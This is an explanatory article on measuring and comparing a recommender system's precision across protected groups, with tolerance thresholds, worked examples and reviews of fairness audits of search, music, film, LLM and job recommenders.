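# Comparing a recommender system's precision across protected groups: measurement, tolerance thresholds and flagged pairs

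## What the audit compares: precision, groups, gaps and flags

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a particular person from a collection too large to look through, such as films, songs, news stories or job vacancies. Its precision is the share of its picks that turn out to be useful. Developers normally compute precision once, over all users together. In a group-fairness audit, the auditor computes it separately for each protected group (people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect) and measures the gaps between groups. The auditor flags any pair of groups whose precision differs by more than the tolerance, a margin the auditor chose beforehand.

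A flag is a reason to investigate, not a finding of discrimination. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the concern behind flags with a site that sends job postings to job seekers, where women might receive poorer results than other users. An overall average can hide this, especially when the badly served group is small.

### From scores to a list

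Most recommenders share one basic design, which *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes for job vacancies. The system scores how well each vacancy appears to match each job seeker. For each job seeker, it then sorts the vacancies from highest score to lowest and shows only the top k, where k is the number that fit on the page or in the email. Large commercial systems often narrow the collection first with a filter that needs less computation. In the design described in *FAIRREC* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a first stage selects a set of candidates, and a second model estimates the probability that the user will click on each one and keeps the k most probable.

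Recommendations depend on a score, which can be built in many ways. Bied and colleagues began with two. One compares what the job seeker asked for with what the vacancy offers and adds up the matches using fixed weights (0.332 for the occupation, 0.332 for skills within it, 0.1 for distance, and less for wage, diploma, hours and the other criteria). The other learns from past hires to score the vacancy a person got above those they didn't. On average, the vacancy that the hiring-based score ranked first for a job seeker came 2,027th under the criteria-based score. An auditor can measure precision without deciding which score is better, or even seeing the score. A testing tool like that of Guo and colleagues only needs to query the recommender and examine the results.

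The auditor has to decide what counts as a hit. Ekstrand and colleagues separate explicit labels, which a person supplies deliberately (a star rating, say), from implicit labels, which the auditor infers from behaviour such as clicks, plays or purchases. Implicit labels are plentiful but can mislead. A click is fair evidence of usefulness in web search, but someone reading the news may get everything they wanted from the headline and never click.

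A precision figure is close to meaningless without a definition of a hit. On a job site, a hit can be a click, an application or a hire, and the choice changes precision by orders of magnitude. In the first French experiment, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten vacancies. Those who got the criteria-based list clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies and applied to 0.45%. In the second experiment, about a year later, about 0.04% of the vacancies on such lists led to a hire. The same kind of list therefore has a precision of 0.042, 0.0045 or 0.0004, depending on what counts as a hit.

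### Precision at k, recall and exposure

Once the hit is settled the arithmetic is short. Precision at k is the number of hits among the top k items, divided by k. Suppose a job seeker sees ten vacancies and finds the ones in positions 1, 3 and 7 useful:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit? | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
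| Precision down to here | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Precision at 3 is 2/3, precision at 5 is 2/5, and precision at 10 is 3/10. The measure ignores order above the cut, so if the three hits sat in positions 8, 9 and 10, precision at 10 would still be 0.30. Ekstrand and colleagues explain that precision at k is the usefulness a reader can expect from picking one of the top k items at random, which is not how most people read a list.

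Recall has the same numerator as precision, but its denominator is the number of useful items in the whole collection. If the site held twelve vacancies that this job seeker would have found useful, recall at 10 is 3/12, or 0.25. Bied and colleagues use recall to score their hiring-based system. They measure the share of people hired in a given week for whom the system had put the vacancy they were hired for in the top k. Each person has exactly one such vacancy, so precision at 10 can never exceed 0.1, even if the system finds the right vacancy for everyone.

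Stanford NLP's textbook chapter *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* notes that precision at k can be calculated without knowing how many relevant items exist in total. But it also describes the measure as the least stable of those in common use and says it does not average well, because that total strongly influences it. If only eight relevant documents exist, a perfect system scores 0.4 at k = 20. Likewise, if a town has four suitable vacancies for nurses, no recommender can give a nurse there a precision at 10 above 0.4. A group whose members have fewer suitable vacancies therefore has a lower maximum precision.

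Selection and exposure rates don't count hits. A selection rate is the share of a group's members or items that the system puts on a list. Exposure is how much visibility they get there, and some measures give higher positions more weight. These rates make most sense for whoever is being recommended, such as the candidates a job site shows to recruiters.

### The receiving side and the recommended side

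A job site usually recommends vacancies to job seekers and job seekers to recruiters who have a vacancy to fill. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), which draws on job seekers' complaints, treats two-sided fairness in job recommendation as covering both.

If women are the protected group, they are on the receiving side when the site sends them vacancies. The group's precision is then the mean, across women, of the share of each woman's ten vacancies that were hits. When the site sends women's profiles to recruiters, the women are on the recommended side, and precision is the share of recommended women whom recruiters then, for example, invited to an interview. A site could have high precision for women in one direction and low precision in the other.

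Two groups can have equal precision but different selection rates. Suppose the site shows a recruiter six men and four women, and the recruiter invites three of the men and two of the women. Precision is 0.5 for both groups. Equal precision on yes/no decisions is called predictive parity. But if the site drew these ten candidates from 60 qualified men and 80 qualified women, it selected 10% of the men and 5% of the women.

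Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems*, argue for monitoring both exposure and accuracy. A system can equalise exposure by showing a disadvantaged group's items to inactive users, which lowers click-through. It can also protect accuracy by showing those items less often.

People with a stake in hiring also tend to mix the two ideas. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), one recruiter held that every job should reach all job seekers, which is a view about exposure. Another said that "fairness is also not wasting candidates time" with suggestions for jobs that would never lead to an invitation. This is a demand for precision in the recommendations candidates receive, and job seekers in the study often made it too.

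Most of the research literature uses "consumers" and "providers" rather than "receiving" and "recommended". Those labels work well for films and songs but badly for jobs. Ekstrand and colleagues use "consumer" for the person who gets the recommendations. But for systems that recommend candidates, *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026) puts the candidates on the consumer side and the recruiters on the provider side, even though the recruiters read the list. "Receiving" and "recommended" are clumsier, but they keep their meaning when the product changes.

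### The audit in steps

The basic procedure is the same on either side.

1. Choose the groups, and state which side of the system they are on.
2. Choose the metric: the value of k and the definition of a hit.
3. Choose the reference, that is, what to compare each group with. It may be every other group, the best-served group, the largest group or the overall average.
4. Set the tolerance.
5. Compute each group's precision from records of past recommendations and their outcomes.
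6. Take the gap between each group and its reference. If every group serves as a reference for every other, this means the gap for each pair.
7. Flag each gap that exceeds the tolerance.

For users, step 5 is what Ekstrand and colleagues call disaggregation, which replaces the average over all users with one average per group and changes nothing else about the evaluation. A gap is the absolute difference between two group averages, gap(G, H) = |precision(G) − precision(H)|. With n groups there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two groups give one gap and ten groups give 45. Guo and colleagues use the largest gap as the recommender's unfairness score, though they apply it to other measures of list quality, not to precision. Their tool also names the groups with the highest and lowest averages, since a developer who wants to repair the system needs to know whom it serves badly.

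*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) formalises the comparison of a group with a fixed target, such as the average over the whole population. The disparity is the group's expected score on the chosen metric minus that target. It is computed on records the auditor keeps apart for the purpose, known as held-out data or an audit trail.

Tang and colleagues use a tolerance because many existing statistical tests for fairness take exact equality as their benchmark. With enough data, such a test will detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, but an auditor often wants to know whether the difference is large enough to be unacceptable in its legal or ethical setting. They therefore treat a disparity above zero and up to the tolerance as real but acceptable, and anything larger as a violation. The tolerance means little unless the auditor writes it down before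 step 5, because someone who has already seen the gaps can find a reason to set it just above the largest one.

### A running example

The following invented example uses the same numbers throughout. A job recommender shows each user ten vacancies, and a hit is a vacancy that the user marks as relevant. The users, who receive the recommendations, fall into four protected groups.

| Group | Users | Precision at 10 | Hits per list of ten |
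|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.300 | 3.00 |
| B | 6,000 | 0.280 | 2.80 |
| C | 900 | 0.262 | 2.62 |
| D | 120 | 0.235 | 2.35 |

These precisions are far higher than any in the French experiments because the example defines a hit generously to keep the arithmetic readable. Within each group, per-user precision has a standard deviation of 0.25. If every vacancy had the same 30% chance of being a hit for every user, luck alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.145, so the example supposes that the system serves some people in each group much better than others.

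The tolerance is 0.05, and every group serves as a reference for every other. Four groups make six pairs:

| Pair | Gap | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.020 | no |
| A–C | 0.038 | no |
| A–D | 0.065 | yes: flag |
| B–C | 0.018 | no |
| B–D | 0.045 | no |
| C–D | 0.027 | no |

Only the gap between groups A and D exceeds the tolerance. On average, a member of D gets 0.65 fewer relevant vacancies in a list of ten than a member of A.

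The flags depend on the comparison and the tolerance, which the auditor chose before counting began. D's precision is the same in the A–D and B–D rows, but only A–D is flagged, because B's precision is somewhat lower than A's. If each group were instead compared with the overall average of 0.290, D would be flagged for falling short by 0.055, while C, which falls short by 0.028, would pass. In the pairwise comparison, a tolerance of 0.04 would also flag B–D, and a tolerance of 0.07 would leave no pairs flagged.

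The rule leaves three questions open. The first is whether precision is the right measure. Precision might be lower for D because the system models D's members less well, but also because there is a shortage of suitable jobs or because D's users mark fewer vacancies as relevant even when they are equally satisfied. A disparity in recommendations also does not always mean worse treatment. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (2021) notes that the groups may simply prefer different items.

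Nothing in the procedure justifies the tolerance of 0.05, and a tolerance that looks strict for one kind of hit can be too loose to detect any shortfall for another. On the French criteria-based lists, where precision measured by clicks was 0.042, a group whose members never clicked on anything would still have been within 0.05 of the average.

The last question is whether the gap is real or due to chance. Group A's precision is based on 100,000 recommendations and group D's on 1,200, of which 282 were hits. Eighteen more hits would have raised D's precision to 0.250 and narrowed the A–D gap to 0.050, within the tolerance. Judging whether another 120 people from group D could plausibly have produced those extra hits requires standard errors, which the simple rule doesn't compute.

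## Precision for the people who receive recommendations

Every user in the running example saw a single list of ten vacancies. On a real site, one person opens the page every morning and another once a month, and the auditor has to combine their histories into one precision figure for the group.

### Counting people or counting recommendations

For each user u, let k(u) be the number of recommendations the user saw, h(u) the number of hits among them, and p(u) = h(u)/k(u) the user's own precision. An auditor can combine the n users of a group in two ways:

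per-user precision = (1/n) × Σ p(u)

pooled precision = Σ h(u) / Σ k(u)

The per-user average weights each person equally, while pooled precision weights each recommendation equally. Suppose a group has two people, one who saw 90 items and found 45 useful, and another who saw 10 and found 1 useful. Their precisions are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.30. The pooled precision is 46/100, or 0.46, because the first person received 90% of the recommendations.

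The difference between the two figures equals the covariance of k(u) and p(u), divided by the average of k(u). Here that is 8/50, or 0.16. If everyone sees the same number of items, as in the running example, the covariance is zero and the figures agree. If heavy users get better recommendations, as one should expect because the recommender has more data about them, pooling gives the higher figure. In their survey, Ekstrand and colleagues treat it as normal for a user with a small profile to get less accurate results.

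Pooling can also produce a gap between groups whose members fare equally well. Suppose another group also has two members with precisions of 0.5 and 0.1, but each saw 50 items. The per-user average is 0.30 in both groups, but the pooled precision is 0.46 for the earlier group and 0.30 for this one, so an auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would flag the pair.

An audit of people should use the per-user average, which calculates precision for each person first and then averages across people. Pooling all recommendations gives the least weight to the people the system serves worst, because someone who gets bad recommendations and gives up contributes few of them. The pooled figure is useful to an operator who wants to know, for example, what share of the site's recommendation slots is wasted. The per-user average is noisier. A person who saw two items can only score 0, 0.5 or 1, so a group with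 many such people needs more members before its average becomes stable. Averaging over lists instead would count a person who asks for nine lists nine times.

The same choice comes up again when the auditor needs an overall average as the reference. Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, reported both an average over all users and a "bucketed" average, which is the mean of the group means. In the running example, an auditor would flag group D against the average over users. The bucketed average is lower, at 0.269, and D falls short of it by only 0.034, which is within the tolerance. D's low precision has a weight of one quarter in the bucketed average and less than one hundredth in the average over users.

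### The ceiling, and three ways round it

A user with r relevant items in the collection has a maximum precision at k of min(r, k)/k, so even a perfect recommender can have different precision for different groups. Suppose each user in one group has 3 relevant items and each user in another has 5. Lists of ten that contain every relevant item have precision 0.3 and 0.5, and an auditor would flag a gap of 0.2 although the system made no mistake.

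The ceiling can also hide a failure. If the system finds all 3 useful items for the first group but only 3 of the 5 for the second, both groups have a precision of 0.3 and the audit passes, even though the second group missed two fifths of its useful items.

In offline tests, researchers hide some of the items a user has rated or played and count how many of them the recommender puts on its list, so r is the number of hidden items. The ceiling then depends largely on how much each person has used the service. Some researchers equalise the ceiling by hiding the same number of items for everyone, while others change the measure.

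R-precision is precision at r, where r is the user's number of relevant items. A person with 3 relevant items gets a score for the top 3 positions and a person with 5 for the top 5, so a perfect list scores 1 for both. The other common measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), gives a hit in position i a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), so a hit in first place counts 1, one in third place 0.5 and one in seventh place 0.33. It then divides the sum of the weights by the highest sum that user's list could have reached. The table applies each measure to two users.

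| | User with 3 relevant items | User with 5 relevant items |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10, perfect list | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Precision at 10, hits in positions 1, 3 and 7 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| R-precision, same list | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| nDCG at 10, same list | 0.86 | 0.62 |

Both corrections remove the unwarranted score gap between perfect lists, but both also discard information. R-precision ignores the hit in position 7, though both users saw all ten items. nDCG gives a person whose only relevant item comes first a perfect 1.0, the same score as a person whose ten items are all useful. If members of a group have few relevant vacancies because the site carries few jobs in their towns, the score does not reflect that shortage. The shortage is a real disadvantage, though perhaps not one that the ranking software caused.

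A third adjustment leaves the measure alone and compares only users with similar amounts of activity. In the running example, suppose that new users in every group have a precision of 0.22 and established users 0.32, and that 20% of A's users are new against 85% of D's. The group averages are then exactly 0.300 and 0.235. The gap within each level of activity is zero, so the auditor usefully learns that the system does badly with new users, but D's members still get an average of 2.35 useful vacancies per list. Ekstrand and colleagues point out in their survey that, by the same reasoning, it would be fair for fans of action films to get good results and fans of documentaries bad ones, which is hard to accept as a definition of fairness. Activity is also partly a result of quality. People who get poor recommendations have less reason to stay, so controlling for their short histories hides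 some of the harm.

### The Bing audit

Mehrotra, Anderson and colleagues (2017) faced these problems when they audited Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*. They used two weeks of logs from February 2016, which covered 32 million views of results pages by 4 million American users on desktops and laptops. They grouped users by the age and sex given at registration. To check these, they predicted each user's age and sex from their searches and dropped anyone whose prediction disagreed. This removes false registrations, but also people who search unlike others of their age or sex, whom a search engine may well serve worst.

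The team had no direct record of satisfaction, so it used four stand-ins. Graded utility is a four-level estimate from a model of search outcome and effort. Reformulation rate is the share of queries that the user then reworded, usually a sign of failure. The other two were the number of clicks on a results page and the number of "successful" clicks, where the user stayed on the clicked page for more than 30 seconds.

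On the raw figures, older users did much better than younger users on all four measures, and men and women did about equally well. Neither finding is reliable evidence about satisfaction. A slow reader can pass the 30-second mark without being any happier with the page. Older and younger users also search for different things. About 30% of older users issued navigational queries, which seek a particular website and are comparatively unambiguous, against 13% of younger users. Younger users issued more rare queries. The similar results for men and women don't prove that they were equally satisfied, because a difference in behaviour could cancel out a real difference in satisfaction.

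Mehrotra and colleagues therefore tried three methods. One of them, context matching, compares groups only where they did practically the same thing. The team selected navigational queries that every group had issued at least ten times, then kept only page views with the same top results and the same final successful click. In this subset, the age differences shrank sharply, and results for men and women were still similar. But the subset held only 1.2 million of the 32 million page views, under 4%, and most came from popular queries, which search engines handle well.

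The team's multilevel model gives up some of that control in order to cover ordinary searches. For each metric it fits

expected value = f⁻¹(α + β × query difficulty)

where f is a standard transformation suited to the metric, and α and β take separate values for every combination of age, sex and topic. The model ties these values together statistically, so that a combination with few searches borrows strength from the others. Fitted to 1.4 million page views, it showed little effect of sex and slightly better values for older users. For successful clicks the age difference was larger on hard queries, exactly the ones that matching tends to discard.

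Pairwise comparison estimates the difference in satisfaction directly. The team compared 2.7 billion pairs of page views, each pair for the same query but from users in different groups. They counted one user as more satisfied only if the metrics differed by more than demographic habits could plausibly explain. For graded utility, the threshold was 2.5 times the largest demographic effect in the multilevel model. They estimated the probability that a user of one age was more satisfied than a user of another. Equal satisfaction would give 0.5, and every estimate lay between 0.44 and 0.56, with older users slightly ahead. The same method gave a similar pattern on a competing search engine, using page clicks from a 2011 consumer panel.

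The team reported no difference between men and women and a slight advantage for older users. They suspected that even this advantage came from habits they had not modelled, since it appeared in two independently built search engines. That is a reasonable reading, but matching can hide a real shortfall, for example if younger users get worse results because their queries are harder for Bing. In their survey, Ekstrand and colleagues therefore treat the matched result as a guide to where engineers should work, and warn that matching may obscure an inequity found mainly in the queries that could not be matched.

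### Films and music

Studies of recommender systems themselves began with public data sets. Most of the evidence came from MovieLens, a site where people rate films, and Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. The studies usually tested collaborative filtering, which recommends items based on patterns in many users' past choices. Ekstrand and Pera tested several such algorithms on 6,040 MovieLens users and 359,347 Last.fm users. They scored the algorithms by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first hit. Several algorithms were moderately more accurate for the dominant groups, and the best version of one algorithm differed by age. When the researchers corrected the test for its tilt towards popular items, several smaller age groups looked better served than the large ones, although the algorithms had not changed.

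A fuller study, *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018), measured nDCG by age and sex on MovieLens 1M, a set of a million ratings, and on two Last.fm collections. Recommendation quality differed significantly between the sexes and, in some cases, between age groups, but larger groups did better only in some cases. Profile size did not explain the differences in a linear model. Retraining the algorithms on data resampled to contain equal numbers of men and women reduced the differences substantially, so at least part of the gap came from the mix of users in the training data. Because this resampling discards some of the men's data, it is better suited to diagnosing the gap than to running a service.

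Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, reproduced and extended this work. Recommendation quality fell steadily for older users, was lower for women than for men, and was higher for users from countries with more users in the data. How much a person used the service and how popular their choices were both strongly predicted quality, and both varied between demographic groups. These findings are in slight tension with the 2018 result on profile size but compatible with it, because activity can explain much of the variation among individuals while men and women with equally long histories still get different results. Popular taste also helps in an offline test because the test counts a good but obscure suggestion as a miss if the user never came across the item.

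*Investigating Potential Factors Associated with Gender Discrimination in Collaborative Recommender Systems* (2020) found that unusual rating behavior did not explain women's less accurate recommendations. Algorithms tend to make worse recommendations to users who rate in unusual ways, and the paper did find a link between unusual rating and recommendation quality among men.

*Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues, 2021) covers a more recent set of 19,972 Last.fm listeners. Women made up 22% of them and had listened to 101 tracks on average, compared with 153 for men. The table shows nDCG at 10 for the study's five collaborative-filtering algorithms.

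| Algorithm | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM (learns which tracks go together) | 0.317 | 0.379 | 0.062 |
| ItemKNN (uses a fixed measure of similarity between tracks) | 0.259 | 0.313 | 0.054 |
| VAE (a neural network) | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.026 |
| ALS (matrix factorisation) | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.022 |
| BPR (matrix factorisation trained on rankings) | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.014 |

Women's scores were lower than men's under all five algorithms. A tolerance of 0.05 on the gap would flag SLIM and ItemKNN, the two most accurate, and pass the rest. Yet women's scores under SLIM are more than double men's under BPR. An operator who switched from SLIM to BPR would clear the flag but reduce women's score from 0.317 to 0.118. The algorithms are much closer in ratio terms, with women's scores between 83% and 89% of men's.

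Ekstrand and colleagues advise caution in their survey about algorithms that simply equalise quality, because one user's good recommendations rarely cause another's bad ones, so there is usually nothing to redistribute. A job that only one applicant can get is an exception, though the site can still show the vacancy to many people.

### Recommenders built on language models

Films and ratings from around 2000 are of little use for evaluating a recommender that is a large language model, which is trained on huge quantities of text and can take a request in ordinary words. Such a system may have no information about a user beyond the request, so auditors have often varied the request and compared the resulting lists.

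*FairEval* (2025) did this with ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both 2024 models, for films and music. Its prompts came in pairs, one neutral (the user is a fan of some artist) and one that adds a trait such as race, religion, age or personality. The researchers measured how much each list overlapped with the neutral one and how much that overlap varied across the values of a trait. For race, the overlap scores for ChatGPT's film lists differed by 0.14 between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring racial identities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

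Overlap with the neutral list is a poor measure of precision. A model that uses the stated trait well will produce a list that differs from the neutral one and suits the user better. If the neutral list fits the majority, a minority user whose list matches it exactly may get poor recommendations. Only people's judgements of the lists can show which ones suit their users.

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, ran a far larger experiment on whose posts get recommended. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic repeatedly picked 10 posts from pools of 100, drawn from 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 authors who had reported their demographics in a survey. The team varied the instructions and how much information the models saw. Given only the text, the models favoured long, negative and opinionated posts about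 news and social issues. These topics made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 or over and 15.3% of those by authors aged 18 to 24. As a result, the oldest authors' share was 3.5 percentage points higher among recommended posts than among those the models passed over. Black authors' share was 1.6 to 2.7 points lower, depending on the model. Adding likes and follower counts generally widened the differences, and also telling the models who the authors were changed little.

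No readers took part, so the experiment recorded no hits and precision can't be calculated for anyone. It does cast doubt on audits that add an identity to a prompt. If a model picks up group differences through what people write about, adding or removing a label may have almost no effect even when the groups get quite different results. Pagan and colleagues established this for authors. It may also hold for recipients, whose requests carry traces of age and background too, but testing that would take an audit that asks recipients what they found useful. The existing studies can't be combined to get an answer either. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, does not pool their numbers because tasks, prompts and metrics differ so much that direct comparison may mislead.

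### Is the gap just taste?

A company whose audit turns up a gap has an obvious defence. People in different groups like different things, some tastes are harder to predict, and a recommender that serves every taste as well as it can will still end up with unequal precision. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who wrote *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, take this seriously enough to propose a different test. A comparison of precision across groups assumes that one person's satisfaction is commensurable with another's, which is notoriously hard to establish. Their test, envy-freeness, compares different lists from the point of view of the same person. A recommender is ε-envy-free if no user would gain more than ε by receiving another user's recommendations:

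u(m, list of n) ≤ u(m, list of m) + ε, for all users m and n

where u(m, list) is the usefulness of a list to user m.

In the running example, the auditor would show some members of D the vacancies that the system had picked for members of A. If the D users marked 21% of them as relevant, their own lists would be better for them, at 23.5%, and the lower precision would be no evidence that the system could have given them something better. If they marked 30%, the system could have given them a better list.

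The comparison needs an experiment, because logs don't record how people would have reacted to lists they never saw. The proposed audit mixes recommendations made for other users into a user's own and keeps a running confidence interval for each source. It stops when another user's recommendations are clearly better, or when none can be better by more than ε. During the test, a safeguard keeps the user's average experience above a set fraction of its normal level. Comparing every pair of users is impractical on a large site, so the researchers relax the standard. With their settings, the audit samples 41 users and compares each with 75 others, however many users the site has. A pass means, with 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of users, no more than 10% of other users have recommendations that would be better for them than their own by over 0.05.

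The researchers also simulated a recommender that has to be equally useful to everyone. On Last.fm data, total usefulness fell by 10%, and 61% of users would have gained more than 0.05 in usefulness from someone else's recommendations. On MovieLens the figures were 5% and 13%. These results are good reasons not to force equality, but much weaker reasons not to measure a gap and investigate it.

Envy-freeness can also miss poor recommendations. In one experiment, the researchers simplified the model until it recommended the same popular items to everybody, and envy vanished because all the lists were identical. A job site could pass the same way by sending every user the vacancies that suit the majority. The test only compares lists the system already makes, so if a model has learned a group's preferences badly for all its members, there may be no better list for them to envy.

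Differences in taste are therefore a weaker defence of a precision gap than they seem. The survey by Ekstrand and colleagues says one cause of unequal quality is a model that applies a single notion of relevance to everybody and has fitted it to the majority. Such a model fails the smaller group because that group's tastes differ from the majority's. The 2018 resampling result fits this account better than the idea that women's preferences are inherently hard to predict, since balancing the training data shrank the gap without changing anyone's taste.

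An auditor can test the defence more easily by trying another algorithm on the same people. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) did so with MovieLens data in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*. They hid five ratings for each of 1,500 test users, so that everyone had the same maximum score, and scored lists with a measure that gives each position 0.8 times the weight of the one above it. An algorithm based on similarity between films served women noticeably worse than men. Matrix factorisation closed the gap, mostly by improving women's recommendations, and did not make men's worse on average. The overall score rose only from 0.057 to 0.061, which was not statistically significant, so a developer who looked only at that score might have rejected the new algorithm. About 30% of users got worse recommendations from it. Across 50 repetitions with different data splits,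 the overall improvement did not appear consistently, but the narrowing of the gender gap did.

The women in that test had the same tastes under both algorithms, so taste cannot explain why their scores were lower under the old one. But if the gap remains under every algorithm an auditor tries, the cause may be taste, or it may be that nobody has yet built a recommender that serves the group well.

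## Precision for the people who are recommended

People who receive recommendations seldom compete with one another, but candidates on a job site compete for places on recruiters' lists, so a precision gap means something different for them. Suppose recruiters invite 30% of the women a site shows them and 20% of the men. If women were receiving the recommendations, the higher figure would mean that the site served them better. When women are the ones being recommended, it may mean that they have to be stronger candidates than men to be shown, and that the site leaves out women who would have done better than some of the men it shows.

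LinkedIn has published several tests for this problem and some of their results. The tests build on predictive parity, which has one definition for yes/no decisions and a stricter one for scores.

### Equal outcomes for equal predictions

For yes/no decisions, predictive parity means equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | shown, G = g) is the same for every group g

Here Y is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and G is the person's group. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) illustrates the definition with a model that predicts who would repay a loan. The model picks 36 people from one group, of whom 28 would repay, and 12 from another, of whom 8 would. Its precision is 0.78 for the first group and 0.67 for the second, so it lacks predictive parity.

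For scores, the definition applies at every score s separately:

E(Y | S = s, G = g) is the same for every group g

The expression on the left is the average outcome of people in group g with score s. Men and women with a score of 0.3 must succeed equally often, and the same applies at every other score. Calibration also requires that people with a score of 0.3 succeed 30% of the time. A recommender that reports double everyone's true chance has predictive parity but is badly calibrated. Terms vary, and Garg and colleagues call the weaker condition calibration and the stronger one well-calibration.

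The definition for scores has a loophole, which DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* with a lending algorithm that predicts default. The algorithm gives every man a score below 0.5 and every woman a score of 0.5 or more. Since no man and woman share a score, there is nothing to compare, and the algorithm satisfies the definition even if the women are the better borrowers. To close the loophole, the definition must also compare people with different scores. If a member of one group has a higher score than a member of another, the first person's expected outcome must not be lower. The lending algorithm then passes only if women default at least as often as men. When the groups' scores overlap only in part, the added comparison also covers people outside the overlap, whom the basic definition leaves untested.

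The test should use the score that decides who is recommended. In many large recommenders, that score is a weighted sum of several predictions, such as the chance of a click and the chance of a comment. DiCiccio and colleagues show that the sum can be miscalibrated even when every component is calibrated. The sum is sure to be calibrated only under a stronger condition, that each prediction is right on average among people who have the same scores on every component.

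In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) divide the company's products by whether the system hands out something limited. Members whom the site suggests as connections, candidates in a recruiter's search and authors whose posts could appear in the news feed all compete for limited places. Because of this scarcity, LinkedIn's standard for them is equal opportunity for equally qualified candidates, which it measures by predictive parity. For people who read the lists, the company checks only that each group's quality of service reaches a minimum.

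Nobody observes qualification directly, so the step from "equally qualified" to "equal outcomes at the same score" needs an argument. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022) give one in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*. They assume that better qualified people get better outcomes on average, and that people with the same score get the same opportunity on average. Under these assumptions, if women with a score of 0.3 succeed more often than men with the same score, the women were better qualified but got no more opportunity. "Qualified" here means only that someone is likely to produce the outcome the system is designed to bring about.

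### Why average precision misleads

Suppose that the job site in the running example also shows candidates to recruiters, and that a hit is an invitation to interview. The site shows every candidate who scores at least 0.2. For members of groups P and Q, the score equals the true chance of an invitation. For members of group R, a fault in the model makes the score half the true chance, so the site shows them only if their true chance is at least 0.4.

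| Group | True chances of those shown | Effective bar | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | half 0.6, half 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Q | half 0.3, half 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| R | all 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, an audit of average precision flags P–Q, which has a gap of 0.15, and passes P–R, which has no gap. Both results are wrong. The site applies the same bar to P and Q, and Q's precision is lower only because Q has fewer outstanding candidates. The site treats R unfairly by hiding people from R who have a chance of 0.3 while showing people from Q with the same chance. The audit does flag Q–R, where the bars differ, but an engineer who took lower precision as the sign of mistreatment would try to help Q instead of R.

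The trouble comes from the make-up of the average:

average precision = effective bar + average amount by which the people shown clear the bar

For P this is 0.2 + 0.2, for Q 0.2 + 0.05 and for R 0.4 + 0. Fairness concerns the bar, but the average also depends on how a group's strong candidates are spread above it, which the site doesn't control. Yu and Saint-Jacques give two similar cases. With a bar of 0.6 for everybody, two groups average 0.78 and 0.75. When the system understates one group's chances by 0.2, so that its members need 0.8 while others need 0.6, both groups average 0.9.

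### Becker and the marginal candidate

Economists faced this problem decades before anyone audited a recommender. The obvious way to look for discrimination is to compare decision rates, such as how often banks approve Black and white applicants with the same income, savings and credit score. That comparison works only if the researcher has adjusted for everything relevant that the bank knew. The outcome test, which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces to the economist Gary Becker, instead compares how the decisions turned out.

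Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) applied the test to mortgages. A bank that discriminates against minority applicants should earn more on its loans to them than on its loans to white borrowers, because it accepts barely profitable white applicants and turns down minority applicants who are just as profitable. The test appeals to auditors because outcomes reflect everything about a borrower that mattered, whether or not the researcher could see it.

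But Becker's argument is about the least profitable loans in each group, while the comparison it recommends covers all loans. A bank can hold minority applicants to a higher standard and still earn the same average profit from both groups, as the job site does with P and R. Economists call this infra-marginality, after the people well clear of the bar, whose results outweigh those of people near it in the average. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina with a statistical model that estimates each group's bar and its spread of risk together, and concluded that the simple outcome test can give misleading results on real data.

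The remedy is to compare marginal precision, the success rate of the recommendations that only just made the list. In the example it is 0.2 for P, 0.2 for Q and 0.4 for R, so an audit would pass the pair P–Q and flag P–R and Q–R. Here, a higher marginal precision indicates harm to the group, because its borderline members had to be more likely to succeed than those of other groups to be recommended.

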